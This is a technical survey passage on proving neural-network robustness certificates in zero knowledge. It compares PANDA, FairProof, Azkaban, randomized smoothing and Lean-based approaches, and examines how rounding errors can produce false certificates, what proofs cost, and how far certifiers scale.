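Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the ball has radius 0.95. For a 784-pixel image, the largest box inside that ball has a radius of only 0.034.

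In a zero-knowledge version, the prover would commit to the weights and prove the class of every noisy copy and the final count. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) already gives a way to prove that a hidden convolutional network made a given prediction, and the prover would need 100,000 of these proofs. The prover could combine them by placing all the copies in one matrix and proving one large product per layer. The ReLUs would be the bottleneck, because PANDA's largest network has 3,072 of them, which means about 307 million lookups across 100,000 copies. CROWN has only about 11 million coefficients to split by sign.

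Smoothing compares better with CROWN on larger networks, because its work per sample grows only in proportion to the number of weights. It also works for any architecture whose predictions the prover can prove, including those for which CROWN's bounds would be too loose to be useful.

An error probability of 0.1% is normal in statistics but dangerous here. If the noise came from a hash of the commitment, a dishonest owner could generate a thousand commitments to the same weights and publish the one with the most favorable noise. The checker should therefore supply the random seed after the owner has committed. The parties can also demand much higher confidence without shrinking the radius much. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering the error probability from 10^−3 to 10^−30 reduces the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

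The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the network on its own, so the owner also has to answer real queries by vote. This multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

### Lean proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. TorchLean (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) formalizes neural networks in Lean. zkPi (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) lets someone prove in zero knowledge that they hold a valid Lean proof of a public theorem. Combining the two might allow a very general certificate, in which the owner proves any property of the network in Lean and keeps the proof secret. No published system does this.

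The difficulty is that the theorem would have to mention the secret weights. A theorem stating only that some robust network matches the public commitment would avoid this, but with a commitment scheme like Hyrax it would prove nothing about the owner's network. Hyrax commitments hide the weights so well that every network of the right size matches every commitment for some choice of the random numbers $r_i$. Nobody can find those numbers for a different network, but a Lean proof only has to show that they exist. An owner could therefore prove the theorem with a network that gives the same answer to every input. The zero-knowledge system would have to link the weights in the theorem to the commitment directly, outside Lean.

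A Lean proof that works through millions of weights would also be very long. A more practical approach would be to prove one public theorem in Lean, stating that for all weights, the network is robust if a given check passes. The owner would then prove in zero knowledge that the check passed, as in PANDA. This Lean proof would contain no secrets, so zkPi would be unnecessary.

Such a theorem would be useful because certifiers have bugs. Duong and colleagues point to competitions in which tools reported a property as proved even though a counterexample existed. Leading certifiers have about 20,000 lines of code, while the checker that Duong and colleagues wrote has 800. A small check is easier to verify in Lean and takes less computation to prove in zero knowledge.

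### Which kind to choose

The table gives the growth for m layers of n units, with N for the number of samples. The radii are for the two-unit network.

| Evidence | What the prover commits to besides the weights | Growth of the work | Largest radius | Zero-knowledge version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | coefficients, limits and lines | m²n³ | 0.667 (box) | exists: PANDA |
| Linear regions | regions and faces visited | up to exponential in the number of ReLUs | 0.354 (ball) | exists: FairProof |
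| Zonotopes | centres and coefficients | m²n³ | 0.683 (box) | exists: Azkaban |
| Branch-and-bound tree | CROWN's values, splits and multipliers | m²n³, plus mn² per leaf | 0.75 (box) | hypothetical |
| Lipschitz bound | at most one extra matrix per layer | mn³ once, then mn² per input | 0.375 (box), 0.75 (ball) | hypothetical; FairZK has the norm proof |
| Randomized smoothing | values in N predictions | Nmn² | applies to a different classifier | hypothetical; proofs of predictions exist |
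| Secret Lean proof | the Lean proof | length of the Lean proof | 0.75 (either) | hypothetical; zkPi has the proof check |
| Random test | values in N predictions | Nmn² | none | exists: Han's system |

For a fully connected network with up to a few million weights, linear bounds are the natural starting point. Zonotopes are preferable if the checker requires a guarantee about rounding. If the bounds narrowly fail to prove a claim that the owner believes is true, adding a small tree on top of them is the most promising extension, because most of the proof stays the same.

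FairProof suits tiny models on tabular data, such as a loan model with a few hidden units. It gives each applicant a radius, whereas PANDA either confirms a radius that the parties chose in advance or is inconclusive.

An owner who must certify thousands of inputs has a strong reason to train for small norms and use a Lipschitz bound, since almost all of the work is done once for all inputs. Smoothing suits networks too large or irregular for the other methods, as long as the owner has the compute to answer every query by vote and the checker accepts a small, stated chance of error.

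## Keeping rounding errors from producing false certificates

A certificate can involve three versions of the same network that handle numbers differently. CROWN's guarantee applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The proof applies to a quantized network, which approximates each real number by a whole number times a scale factor. The network that answers customers' queries usually runs in floating point, which rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216.

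If the margin is thin, any of these differences can turn it negative. Cryptography does not protect against this, because an honest prover can follow the agreed rounding rules exactly and still get a bound that is too optimistic.

### Scaling factors and the rescaling proof

PANDA represents a real number $x$ with a whole number $q_x$ and a scaling factor $S_x$, where $q_x \approx x \cdot S_x$. The weights and biases of a layer typically share one factor. To add two numbers, the prover converts them to the same scaling factor. To multiply them, it multiplies their whole numbers and their factors. For example, if 0.372 and 0.255 both have a factor of 1,000, the whole number for their product is 372 × 255 = 94,860, and its factor is 1,000,000.

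The field has room for several such products in a row, but the lookup tables do not. A table with an entry for every 14-bit number has 16,384 entries, while one for every product of two such numbers would need about 268 million. The prover therefore has to keep returning to a smaller factor $S_z$, using

$$q_z = \left\lfloor \frac{S_z\, q_x}{S_x} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. To prove this step, it commits to the remainder $r$ and shows that

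$$S_z \cdot q_x = S_x \cdot q_z + r, \qquad 0 \le r < S_x.$$

In the example, 1,000 × 94,860 = 1,000,000 × 94 + 860,000, so the result is 94, which stands for 0.094. The limits on $r$ ensure that only one answer is possible. Without them, the prover could claim a result of 90 and a remainder of 4,860,000, which also satisfies the equation.

The result is always rounded down, even when it is negative, so −0.09486 becomes −0.095. This is safe for a lower limit, but it can make an upper limit too small. For example, a claim may require the upper limit $U$ to be at most $u = 0$. If $U$ is really 0.0004 and the step is 0.001, $U$ rounds down to 0 and the claim wrongly passes.

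Upper limits inside the network have the same problem. Suppose a unit's total can reach 2.39, but the prover rounds this down to 2.2 and so draws the ReLU's upper line over an interval that is too short. The line through the ReLU's values at −0.2 and 2.2 is on or above the ReLU between those points, but at 2.39 the line reaches only about 2.374, while the ReLU is 2.39. Checking the line at the two rounded ends cannot reveal this error.

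The prover could prove rounding up just as easily by showing that $S_z \cdot q_x = S_x \cdot q_z - r$ with the same limits on $r$, which gives 95 in the first example. Coefficients need more care because the safe direction depends on the sign of the number they multiply. One solution is to round them either way and add the largest possible error to the constant term.

### A false certificate from one rounded line

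The two-unit network from the CROWN example shows how a single rounded line can produce a false certificate. Let the bias in the margin be 1.0 instead of 1.5, so that

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 1.0.$$

With the same input and a radius of 0.6, the true minimum is −0.2, so the network is not robust. At the input (1, −0.6), for instance, the rival class scores 0.2 higher. Exact CROWN gives a lower bound of −0.3 and correctly issues no certificate.

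Now suppose the prover can only store multiples of 0.2. The ends of the input box, the bias and the limits −0.2 and 2.2 are all such multiples, so they stay exact. The only values that need rounding are the slope and intercept of the upper line, $\tfrac{11}{12}z + \tfrac{11}{60}$. Rounding both down gives $0.8z$. The backward pass then produces

$$y \ge z_1 - 0.8z_2 + 1.0 = 0.2x_1 + 1.8x_2 + 1.0,$$

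whose lowest value in the box is 0.08 − 1.08 + 1.0 = 0.0. This satisfies the condition $y \ge 0$, so the certifier would accept a false claim. All the arithmetic after the rounding is correct.

Checking the rounded line at both endpoints catches the error. An upper line must not be below the ReLU at either endpoint. The check rejects this line because its value is −0.16 at −0.2, where the ReLU is 0, and 1.76 at 2.2, where the ReLU is 2.2.

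The prover can instead round outward, which means choosing a line that is certain to stay above the function. The line $z + 0.2$ gives 0 at the left end and 2.4 at the right end, and passes. It leads to

$$y \ge 2x_2 + 0.8 \ge -0.4.$$

| Upper line | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exact, $\tfrac{11}{12}z + \tfrac{11}{60}$ | −0.3 | no certificate |
| rounded down, $0.8z$ | 0.0 | false certificate |
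| rounded outward, $z + 0.2$ | −0.4 | no certificate |

Outward rounding loosens the bound by 0.1 here, so the owner of a robust network can fail to get a certificate. Smaller rounding steps loosen it less. With steps of 0.01, the line $0.92z + 0.19$ is above the ReLU at both ends and gives a bound of −0.31.

PANDA's published check for ReLUs requires the line to equal the function at both ends. This rejects $0.8z$, but it also rejects the valid line $z + 0.2$, and no line with a slope and intercept in steps of 0.2 can pass. Zhong and colleagues state the two equations without a tolerance for rounding. A tolerance in both directions would accept lines that are slightly too low. It would be safer to replace the equations with two comparisons that require the line to be at or above the function at both ends. Checking the ends is enough because a ReLU only bends upwards. The comparisons would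 add about 6,000 lookups per certificate on PANDA's largest network, where a certificate already needs millions.

### What PANDA's tests establish

Zhong and colleagues compared PANDA's bounds with those of ordinary CROWN, using 14 bits for every network except one. PANDA certified every claim that CROWN had certified, which shows that rounding rarely prevents an owner from getting a certificate. But they ran PANDA only on those claims, so the comparison does not show that rounding never produces a false certificate. The danger is that PANDA will certify a claim that CROWN does not. CROWN failed to certify 225 of 300 claims about two text classifiers and a network that controls a lunar lander. Running PANDA on those 225 would have been a more useful test of soundness.

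The paper also reports the drift, the percentage difference between the two output bounds. For the normally trained ReLU networks with three or four layers of 1,024 units, it was at most 0.03%. It was larger with curved activation functions, whose lookup tables contain only rounded values, and it grew with depth. With tanh, it rose from 1.83% for three layers to 6.33% for four. The only network with 8 bits, a tiny one from FairProof's tests, had a drift of −12.6%, based on a single claim. The paper nevertheless describes the drift as limited to single-digit percentages.

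It does not define the sign either, so a reader cannot tell whether −12.6% means a looser or a tighter bound. The results include both signs, which suggests that PANDA's bounds were sometimes tighter than CROWN's. A tighter bound can still be valid because CROWN's bounds leave some slack, but consistent outward rounding would rarely produce one.

The risk also depends on whether the absolute error could move a bound across the limit in the claim, which a percentage alone doesn't show. A drift of 6.33% is about 0.006 if the bound is 0.1 and about 0.63 if it is 10. An absolute error measured in tests would still describe only the tested inputs, but a certificate needs an error limit that holds for the input it covers.

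Zhong and colleagues write that they have not established the numerical soundness of PANDA's rounded constraints. An accepted proof therefore shows that the committed numbers satisfy those constraints, but it does not prove that the quantized network is robust, let alone a floating-point version. They expect higher precision to reduce the rounding error, but they leave proving a limit on it to future work.

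### Carrying the rounding error through the computation

Azkaban already has such a guarantee. According to Zhong and colleagues, it applies interval analysis to its fixed-point arithmetic, so quantization provably preserves soundness. Fixed-point numbers are scaled integers, like PANDA's. The analysis treats each one as a range, as interval bound propagation does, and rounds both ends outward.

In the two-unit example with steps of 0.2, the slope 11/12 becomes the interval [0.8, 1.0] and the intercept 11/60 becomes [0, 0.2]. In the resulting bound on the margin, the coefficient of $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.2, the coefficient of $x_2$ is between 1.8 and 2.0, and the constant is between 0.8 and 1.0. The worst-case value in the box is 0 − 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, the same as with the outward-rounded line. The prover doesn't need to work out which way to round each coefficient safely, because the interval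 covers both directions.

Azkaban's certifier comes from DeepZ, which is sound for networks that run in floating point. That soundness does not automatically carry over to a zero-knowledge version, because finite-field arithmetic replaces the floating-point operations whose errors DeepZ takes into account. The rounding in the proof therefore needs its own analysis, which may not cover the rounding in the network that serves customers.

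Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's approach to PANDA. The matrix products would help, because field arithmetic is exact for them and only the rescaling afterwards introduces rounding. In 32-bit floating point, by contrast, a sum of 1,024 products can accumulate a relative error of about 2^−14 in the worst case. But PANDA's rounded coefficients pass through further matrix products, which can amplify their errors, so the published drift isn't enough to determine how many certificates would survive.

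### Certifying the network that runs in floating point

A certifier can also have errors in its design or its code. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for specifying certifiers and an automatic procedure that verifies their soundness for arbitrary network architectures within minutes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, goes further with a verified program that avoids rounding errors by using exact fractions. However, its guarantee still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. Researchers have shown that certifiers that make this assumption can accept false claims about floating-point networks, even when they are formally verified.

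Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, closes this gap for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds. Floating-point networks have no useful Lipschitz bound $K$, because rounding makes their outputs jump. Murray's argument therefore switches between the two kinds of arithmetic:

1. It starts with the floating-point margin $\hat y(x_0)$ at the original input and subtracts $E_0$, the most by which this can differ from the real margin there.
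2. It moves to any other input within distance ε in real arithmetic, where the margin can fall by at most $K\varepsilon$.
3. It returns to floating point at the new input and subtracts $E_\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the two margins anywhere in the region.

The network is robust in floating point if

$$\hat y(x_0) - K\varepsilon - (E_0 + E_\varepsilon) > 0.$$

The certifier computes the error limits layer by layer. If the values entering a layer are off by at most $D$, the values leaving it are off by at most

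$$D' = \alpha D + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is approximately the most by which the layer can stretch a change and $\beta$ is the new rounding error. The new error grows with the layer's width and with the size of the values it handles. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but the Python program that applies it is not itself verified.

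The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier accepts for networks running in 32-bit floating point. For the last column, the certifier uses an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the sizes of the network's values and part of its error, instead of assuming the worst case.

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
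| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses little, so the network's size does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the certificate covers only a small change to it. On CIFAR-10, the input's length plus the radius is 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, the loss also grew with the width of the layers, from 0.42 percentage points at 128 units to 5.93 at 1,024 units.

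Accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic, which large models often use, the method certified nothing. At 16-bit precision, the worst-case relative errors for a layer with 3,072 inputs add up to more than 100%. Murray notes that many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and that modelling this would probably help.

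DeepPoly, a certifier that carries linear bounds through a network much as CROWN does, accounts for rounding at every operation of its analysis. This can greatly reduce the number of images it certifies. Murray ran DeepPoly's graphics-processor version in a configuration that favours it by undercounting 32-bit rounding. On EMNIST-Balanced, the share of images both correctly classified and certified still fell from 54.54% to 0.69%, while on MNIST it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%. Murray's method loses less because it subtracts one error limit from the final margin.

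The same idea should work for CROWN. If CROWN proves that the margin in real arithmetic is at least $L$ everywhere in the box, the floating-point margin is at least $L - E_\varepsilon$. The owner would have to prove that $L$ exceeds $E_\varepsilon$. Murray's error limits hold in a ball, which must have a radius of 28ε to contain the box around a 784-pixel image. No published zero-knowledge system includes such a check. Most of the extra work would be the one-time proof of the weight matrices' norms.

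α,β-CROWN and Marabou both assume real arithmetic, for the network and for their own calculations. A flawless zero-knowledge proof that one of them accepted a network would therefore still leave this gap open.

### Comparing the original with its quantized copy

Quantizing the weights creates a separate error, because the committed whole numbers may not exactly match the weights in use. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bound the difference between the outputs of a real-valued ReLU network and its quantized copy for every input in a box. They pass a zonotope through each network and subtract one result from the other.

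Rounding is difficult to handle because it turns a smooth line into a staircase. The quantized network also clamps its values, moving anything outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it. Debbas and colleagues enclose both operations between one pair of parallel lines. Away from the clamping limits, these lines are $z - 0.5$ and $z + 0.5$, because rounding to the nearest whole number changes a value by at most half. Handling the operations together adds one new unknown per unit instead of two. They prove that the lines always enclose the staircase and that no closer pair of parallel lines would.

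At the two smallest radii tested on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, zonotopes with extra constraints gave error limits that were on average 70–85% narrower than those from QEBVerif's symbolic analysis, an earlier method. They also took 65–80% less time. At larger radii, QEBVerif gave tighter limits. Plain zonotopes were on average nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif, with looser but still valid limits.

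These limits could help an owner transfer a certificate from the quantized copy to the original if the certified margin exceeds the possible difference between the two. PANDA rounds down instead of to the nearest number, so the lines would have to be $z - 1$ and $z$. The method also compares two networks and does not cover the rounding in CROWN's own coefficients and limits, which would still have to be rounded outward.

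An owner can avoid part of the problem by using the committed weights in the product. A 14-bit whole number divided by a power of two fits exactly into the 32-bit format, so both networks can have identical weights, leaving only the rounding during execution. A proof can also follow floating-point rules directly, as the system in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* does for individual predictions.

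### What a checker should demand

A checker should first require outward rounding at every step that affects the bound, meaning that upper limits round up and lower limits round down. Every rounded line must also pass an endpoint check in the safe direction. These requirements are part of the public rules, so the checker can confirm them without seeing any weights. A soundness proof for the rules, ideally computer-checked, would cover every later certificate.

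The statement should also fix the number of bits, the scaling factors (or a public rule for choosing them), and the number format of the network in use. A dishonest owner who could choose the scaling factors freely might look for a step size at which rounding helps the network pass. In the two-unit example, rounding the upper line down gives a false certificate with steps of 0.2 but not with steps of 0.1, where the bound is −0.2.

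Finally, the certified margin should exceed a proven bound on the total error that outward rounding does not cover. This error comes from rounding when the network runs and from any difference between the committed and deployed weights. If it is at most 0.02, a robustness claim should require the entries of $u$ to be below −0.02 instead of 0. The bound depends on the secret weights, so the owner has to prove it too.

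## What a proof costs and how large a network it can cover

Every check in the rules, including those that control rounding, makes a proof take longer to produce. In PANDA's tests, proving that CROWN accepted a four-layer network took about 500 times as long as running CROWN. Even so, a proof for a fully connected network with a few million weights takes only minutes. As networks grow, the certifier usually reaches its limits before the proof system does.

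### PANDA's measurements

Zhong and colleagues ran each job on one core of a server processor (an AMD EPYC 9575F) with at most 72 GiB of memory. They began with 100 tests per network, dropped the MNIST images that the network misclassified, and produced proofs only for claims that CROWN had already certified. The tiny network from FairProof got a single test. These are the average results for some of the MNIST networks:

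| Layers × hidden units per layer | Activation | Time to prove (s) | Time to check (s) | Proof size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | ReLU | 22.8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 3 × 20 | ReLU | 42.6 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 2 × 1,024 | ReLU | 41.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 101.6 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 226.1 | 9.6 | 17 |
| 4 × 1,024 | sigmoid | 327.5 | 14.1 | 31 |
| 4 × 1,024 | tanh | 333.9 | 14.3 | 32 |

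The layer count includes the output layer, so the four-layer networks have three hidden layers. They have 2.9 million parameters each.

Running CROWN without a proof takes 0.44 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network, and even checking the proof takes about 22 times as long. Cryptographers often use such proofs to let a weak computer check work that it lacks the resources to do itself. Here the checker would finish sooner by running CROWN, so the only reason to use a proof is that the weights are secret. The proof is also larger than the weights, which would fit into 12 MB in 32-bit format.

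All these times come from the prototype that does not yet hide the weights. If a zero-knowledge version doubled the prover's time, the four-layer ReLU proof would take seven and a half minutes.

Networks with identical layer sizes can also differ in running time and proof size. A four-layer ReLU network trained on adversarial examples needed 172 seconds and 16 MB of proofs, compared with 226 seconds and 17 MB for another network with the same layer sizes. Zhong and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the size of a proof depends on the weights, it leaks a little information about them, so a finished system should pad its proofs to a fixed size.

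### Where the time goes

For some three-layer networks, Zhong and colleagues broke the prover's time down by task, averaged over five claims each. The figures are in seconds.

| Task | 20 units, ReLU | 1,024 units, ReLU | 1,024 units, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 43.6 | 66.1 | 144.4 |
| Commitments | 0.9 | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Proofs of matrix products | 0.4 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Other cryptography | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
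| Ordinary computation, including CROWN | 0.01 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| Lookups as a share of the total | 97% | 62% | 73% |

With sigmoid activations and 1,024 units, the share is 75%. Proving the matrix products takes little computation with Thaler's protocol, but there is no similar method for the lookups that handle signs and rounding.

Lookups also take a large fixed amount of time, because the prover has to process the whole public tables even if it has only a few thousand secret values. This is why lookups take up most of the proving time on tiny networks. Going from 20 to 1,024 units per layer multiplies the number of coefficients by about 80 but increases the lookup time by only half.

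The extra time for tanh also seems to be mostly fixed. Its lookups add 70 seconds with 20 units per layer and 78 seconds with 1,024. The numerical search for CROWN's tangent lines, which PANDA keeps out of the proof, takes less than a millisecond.

### FairProof on its own network and on MNIST

Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof on the same type of processor. FairProof's developers had not released the code for the preparation phase, so Zhong and colleagues rewrote it and tested it against the one published example, a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 units trained on the Adult dataset.

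| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 66.0 s (9.2 s of it once per network) | 34.9 s |
| Time to check | 0.02 s | 1.21 s |
| Proof size | 19 KB | 4 MB |

PANDA generates a proof in about half the time, but FairProof's proof is about 200 times smaller and can be checked about 60 times faster. The comparison uses only one input, and the two systems prove different statements. FairProof might be the better choice at this size for a bank that sends certificates to customers' phones. Yadav and colleagues measured similar costs on a German credit dataset, averaging 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB per applicant on an Intel i9 processor.

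FairProof stops working soon after that. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 20 units, the preparation took 32 minutes. Four of the five proofs then ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth used up 512 GiB of memory. With a second hidden layer of 20 units, or a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, even the preparation had not finished after 12 hours. PANDA proves claims about these three networks in 23 to 43 seconds.

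### A batch of 300 inputs

One certificate covers one small box, so a checker will usually want many. For 300 inputs on the four-layer ReLU network, the measured averages add up to:

- **Proving:** 300 × 226 seconds, or about 19 hours on one core.
- **Checking:** 300 × 9.6 seconds, or 48 minutes.
- **Sending:** 300 × 17 MB, or about 5 GB.

The certificates are independent, so the owner can produce them in parallel. With 300 cores, the batch would take about four minutes but need 21 TiB of memory, at 72 GiB per core. Covering all nine rival digits instead of one should add little work, because they share the computation on the hidden layers.

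Any company that can train such a network can afford a batch of this size. A million certificates would be harder for a regulator to handle, since checking them would take 111 days on one core and the proofs would fill 17 TB.

### Estimates for deeper and wider networks

According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA's running time grows as m²n³, like CROWN's. For networks with few layers, counting the large matrix products is more accurate. An m-layer network needs (m − 1)(m − 2) of them, so a two-layer network needs none, a three-layer network needs two, and a four-layer network needs six.

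The measured times fit this count closely. Going from two layers to three adds two products and 60 seconds, or 30 seconds per product. Going from three to four adds four products and 124 seconds, or 31 seconds per product. An eight-layer network of the same width has 7.1 million parameters and needs 42 products, so a proof should take about 42 + 42 × 31 seconds, or 22 minutes. Scaling the four-layer time by m² would give 15 minutes.

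Doubling the width of the four-layer network to 2,048 units gives 10 million parameters. A realistic estimate of the proving time is 15 minutes. It would rise eightfold, to 30 minutes, if all of it grew with n³, but the time for lookups and commitments grows with the number of matrix entries, which at most quadruples, and part of the lookup time does not grow at all.

At a more extreme width of 10,240, the network would have 218 million parameters. By the same reasoning, a proof would take 6 hours if proving time grows with n² and 2.6 days if it grows with n³. Memory would probably run out first. A field element takes 32 bytes, so one copy of all the coefficients would fill about 22 GB, and the prover also needs their positive parts, negative parts and remainders. Together these would already exceed 72 GiB.

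All these estimates assume one core, the prototype without zero knowledge, and the same 14-bit numbers. The 14-bit assumption is doubtful for deep networks, because PANDA's rounding drift grew with depth. The estimates also assume that CROWN can still certify some robustness.

### The certifier usually fails first

PANDA's smaller test networks show that a fast proof doesn't help when the certifier returns "unknown". One of them classifies whether a text asks if its reader is talking to a robot. It has about 4,000 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 units. PANDA needs only 20 seconds per proof for this network, but CROWN certified just 3 of the 100 claims about it. CROWN certified 18 of 100 claims about a network that controls a lunar lander. Some of the uncertified claims may be false, but better cryptography would not enable the owner to get a certificate for the true ones.

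An annual competition measures how well the leading certifiers perform. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first of seven programs. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

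Another entry, SuperSimple, is useful for judging PANDA because, after running an attack to look for counterexamples, it tries only CROWN and α-CROWN, the two methods that PANDA's rules cover. It proved 544 claims, about a quarter of the winner's total. That count understates what the two methods can do, because SuperSimple has results for fewer groups of claims and the organizers of some groups had removed every claim that CROWN proves easily.

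The comparison is fairer on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks because nobody filtered those claims. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each and found 139 true. SuperSimple proved 54 of those 139. Most of the other 85 needed some form of splitting, so a zero-knowledge version of branch-and-bound could more than double the number of certificates for these networks. The organizers hope eventually to require programs to output a proof for every claim they report as true, which would supply much of the evidence that a zero-knowledge version needs.

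Here is how α,β-CROWN did on some of the other groups:

| Networks | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Seven-layer image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image generators with five inputs | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. The generators are the largest networks in the table, but their input regions have only five dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a small colour photograph. The CIFAR-100 networks have up to 19 convolutional layers, and their developers used CROWN during training to make them easier to certify. PANDA covers only fully connected networks, so it could not yet prove these results.

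Most of the claims in the second row are false. The certifier found counterexamples to 127 of the 180, even though two of the three training methods used for these networks were meant to make them robust. No certifier or proof system can help the owner prove those 127 claims.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to certify than the networks in PANDA's tests. Their central operation, attention, multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, and uses exponentials and division. α,β-CROWN can bound these operations, but PANDA has rules only for ReLUs and S-shaped functions.

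The competition includes two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones would be too difficult. They have two or three layers, three attention heads each and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The claims allow each pixel to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

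α,β-CROWN can prove a good part of these claims. It left 209 claims in the main track unsettled, and at least 91 of those were about other networks. It must therefore have settled at least 82 of the 200 claims about transformers. Nearly all of those must be proofs, because the team had removed the images for which an attack succeeded.

The competition's text problems involve certifying only a small classifier, not a transformer. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is shortened to 30, and the classifier takes these as input. The input region is the smallest box that contains a sentence and a set of automatically generated rewordings. A proof covers everything in that box, but another rewording of the same sentence can fall outside it.

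Proof systems can handle much larger transformers than certifiers can. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that proves a run of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the competition's transformers.

### The accuracy cost of certifiable networks

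Owners can make a network easier to certify through certified training, which computes bounds on the network's output during training and penalizes the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with both this method and adversarial examples. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness. The last column shows the share that α,β-CROWN could not decide within 1,000 seconds.

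| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

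Good ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks in the table are about 10 points below that at a radius of 2/255 and nearly 40 points below it at 8/255. Their simpler design explains part of the gap, but the standard network loses 26 points when trained for the larger radius instead of the smaller one, with no change in design. Few companies would accept that loss in a product, and even the larger radius covers only changes that are hard to see.

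The certifier also limits the result for the wide network at 2/255. This network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of its images. If most of those images are in fact robust, the wide network is both more accurate and more robust.

PANDA would do worse than these figures suggest, because it has no branch-and-bound. The competition's 60 claims about these six networks were chosen to include many hard ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and SuperSimple proved none.

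Certified training could, however, greatly reduce the computation a proof requires. Networks trained for tight interval bounds can often be certified with interval bound propagation alone, though this training would make the owner's network less accurate. The prover would have to establish the absolute values of the weights once per network. Each certificate would then require matrix-vector products instead of products of two large matrices, and a few thousand lookups instead of millions.

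### Cheaper circuits

A proof system works on a circuit, which is the full list of equations and checks that the secret values must satisfy. Programs that generate circuits for neural networks build them from ready-made blocks, and each block has its own safety checks. For example, if one block checks that a number is at most 20 and the next checks that it is at most 10, the first check is redundant.

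Removing such checks is risky because two checks can each be redundant only while the other is in place. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that both x and y are between 0 and 10. Either check follows from the equation and the other check, but if both are removed, a dishonest prover can use x = 50 and y = −40.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids this problem. The tool computes the possible range of every value in the circuit and records which checks each conclusion depends on. It removes a check only if the remaining ones still imply it without circular reasoning. On average, it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%, with a best-case time reduction of 72.8%. Earlier optimizers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints in the same circuits.

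Xue and colleagues tested circuits that prove a network's predictions, not a certifier's run. PANDA's rules are handwritten, so they may have less to remove, but they include at least one large redundancy. The positive and negative parts of a coefficient always add up to the coefficient, so PANDA doesn't need a separate lookup for the negative part. Removing that lookup would save about 11 million lookups per certificate on the largest network. With Hyrax, the checker can compute the commitment to the negative parts itself by subtracting the commitment to the positive parts from the commitment to the coefficients.

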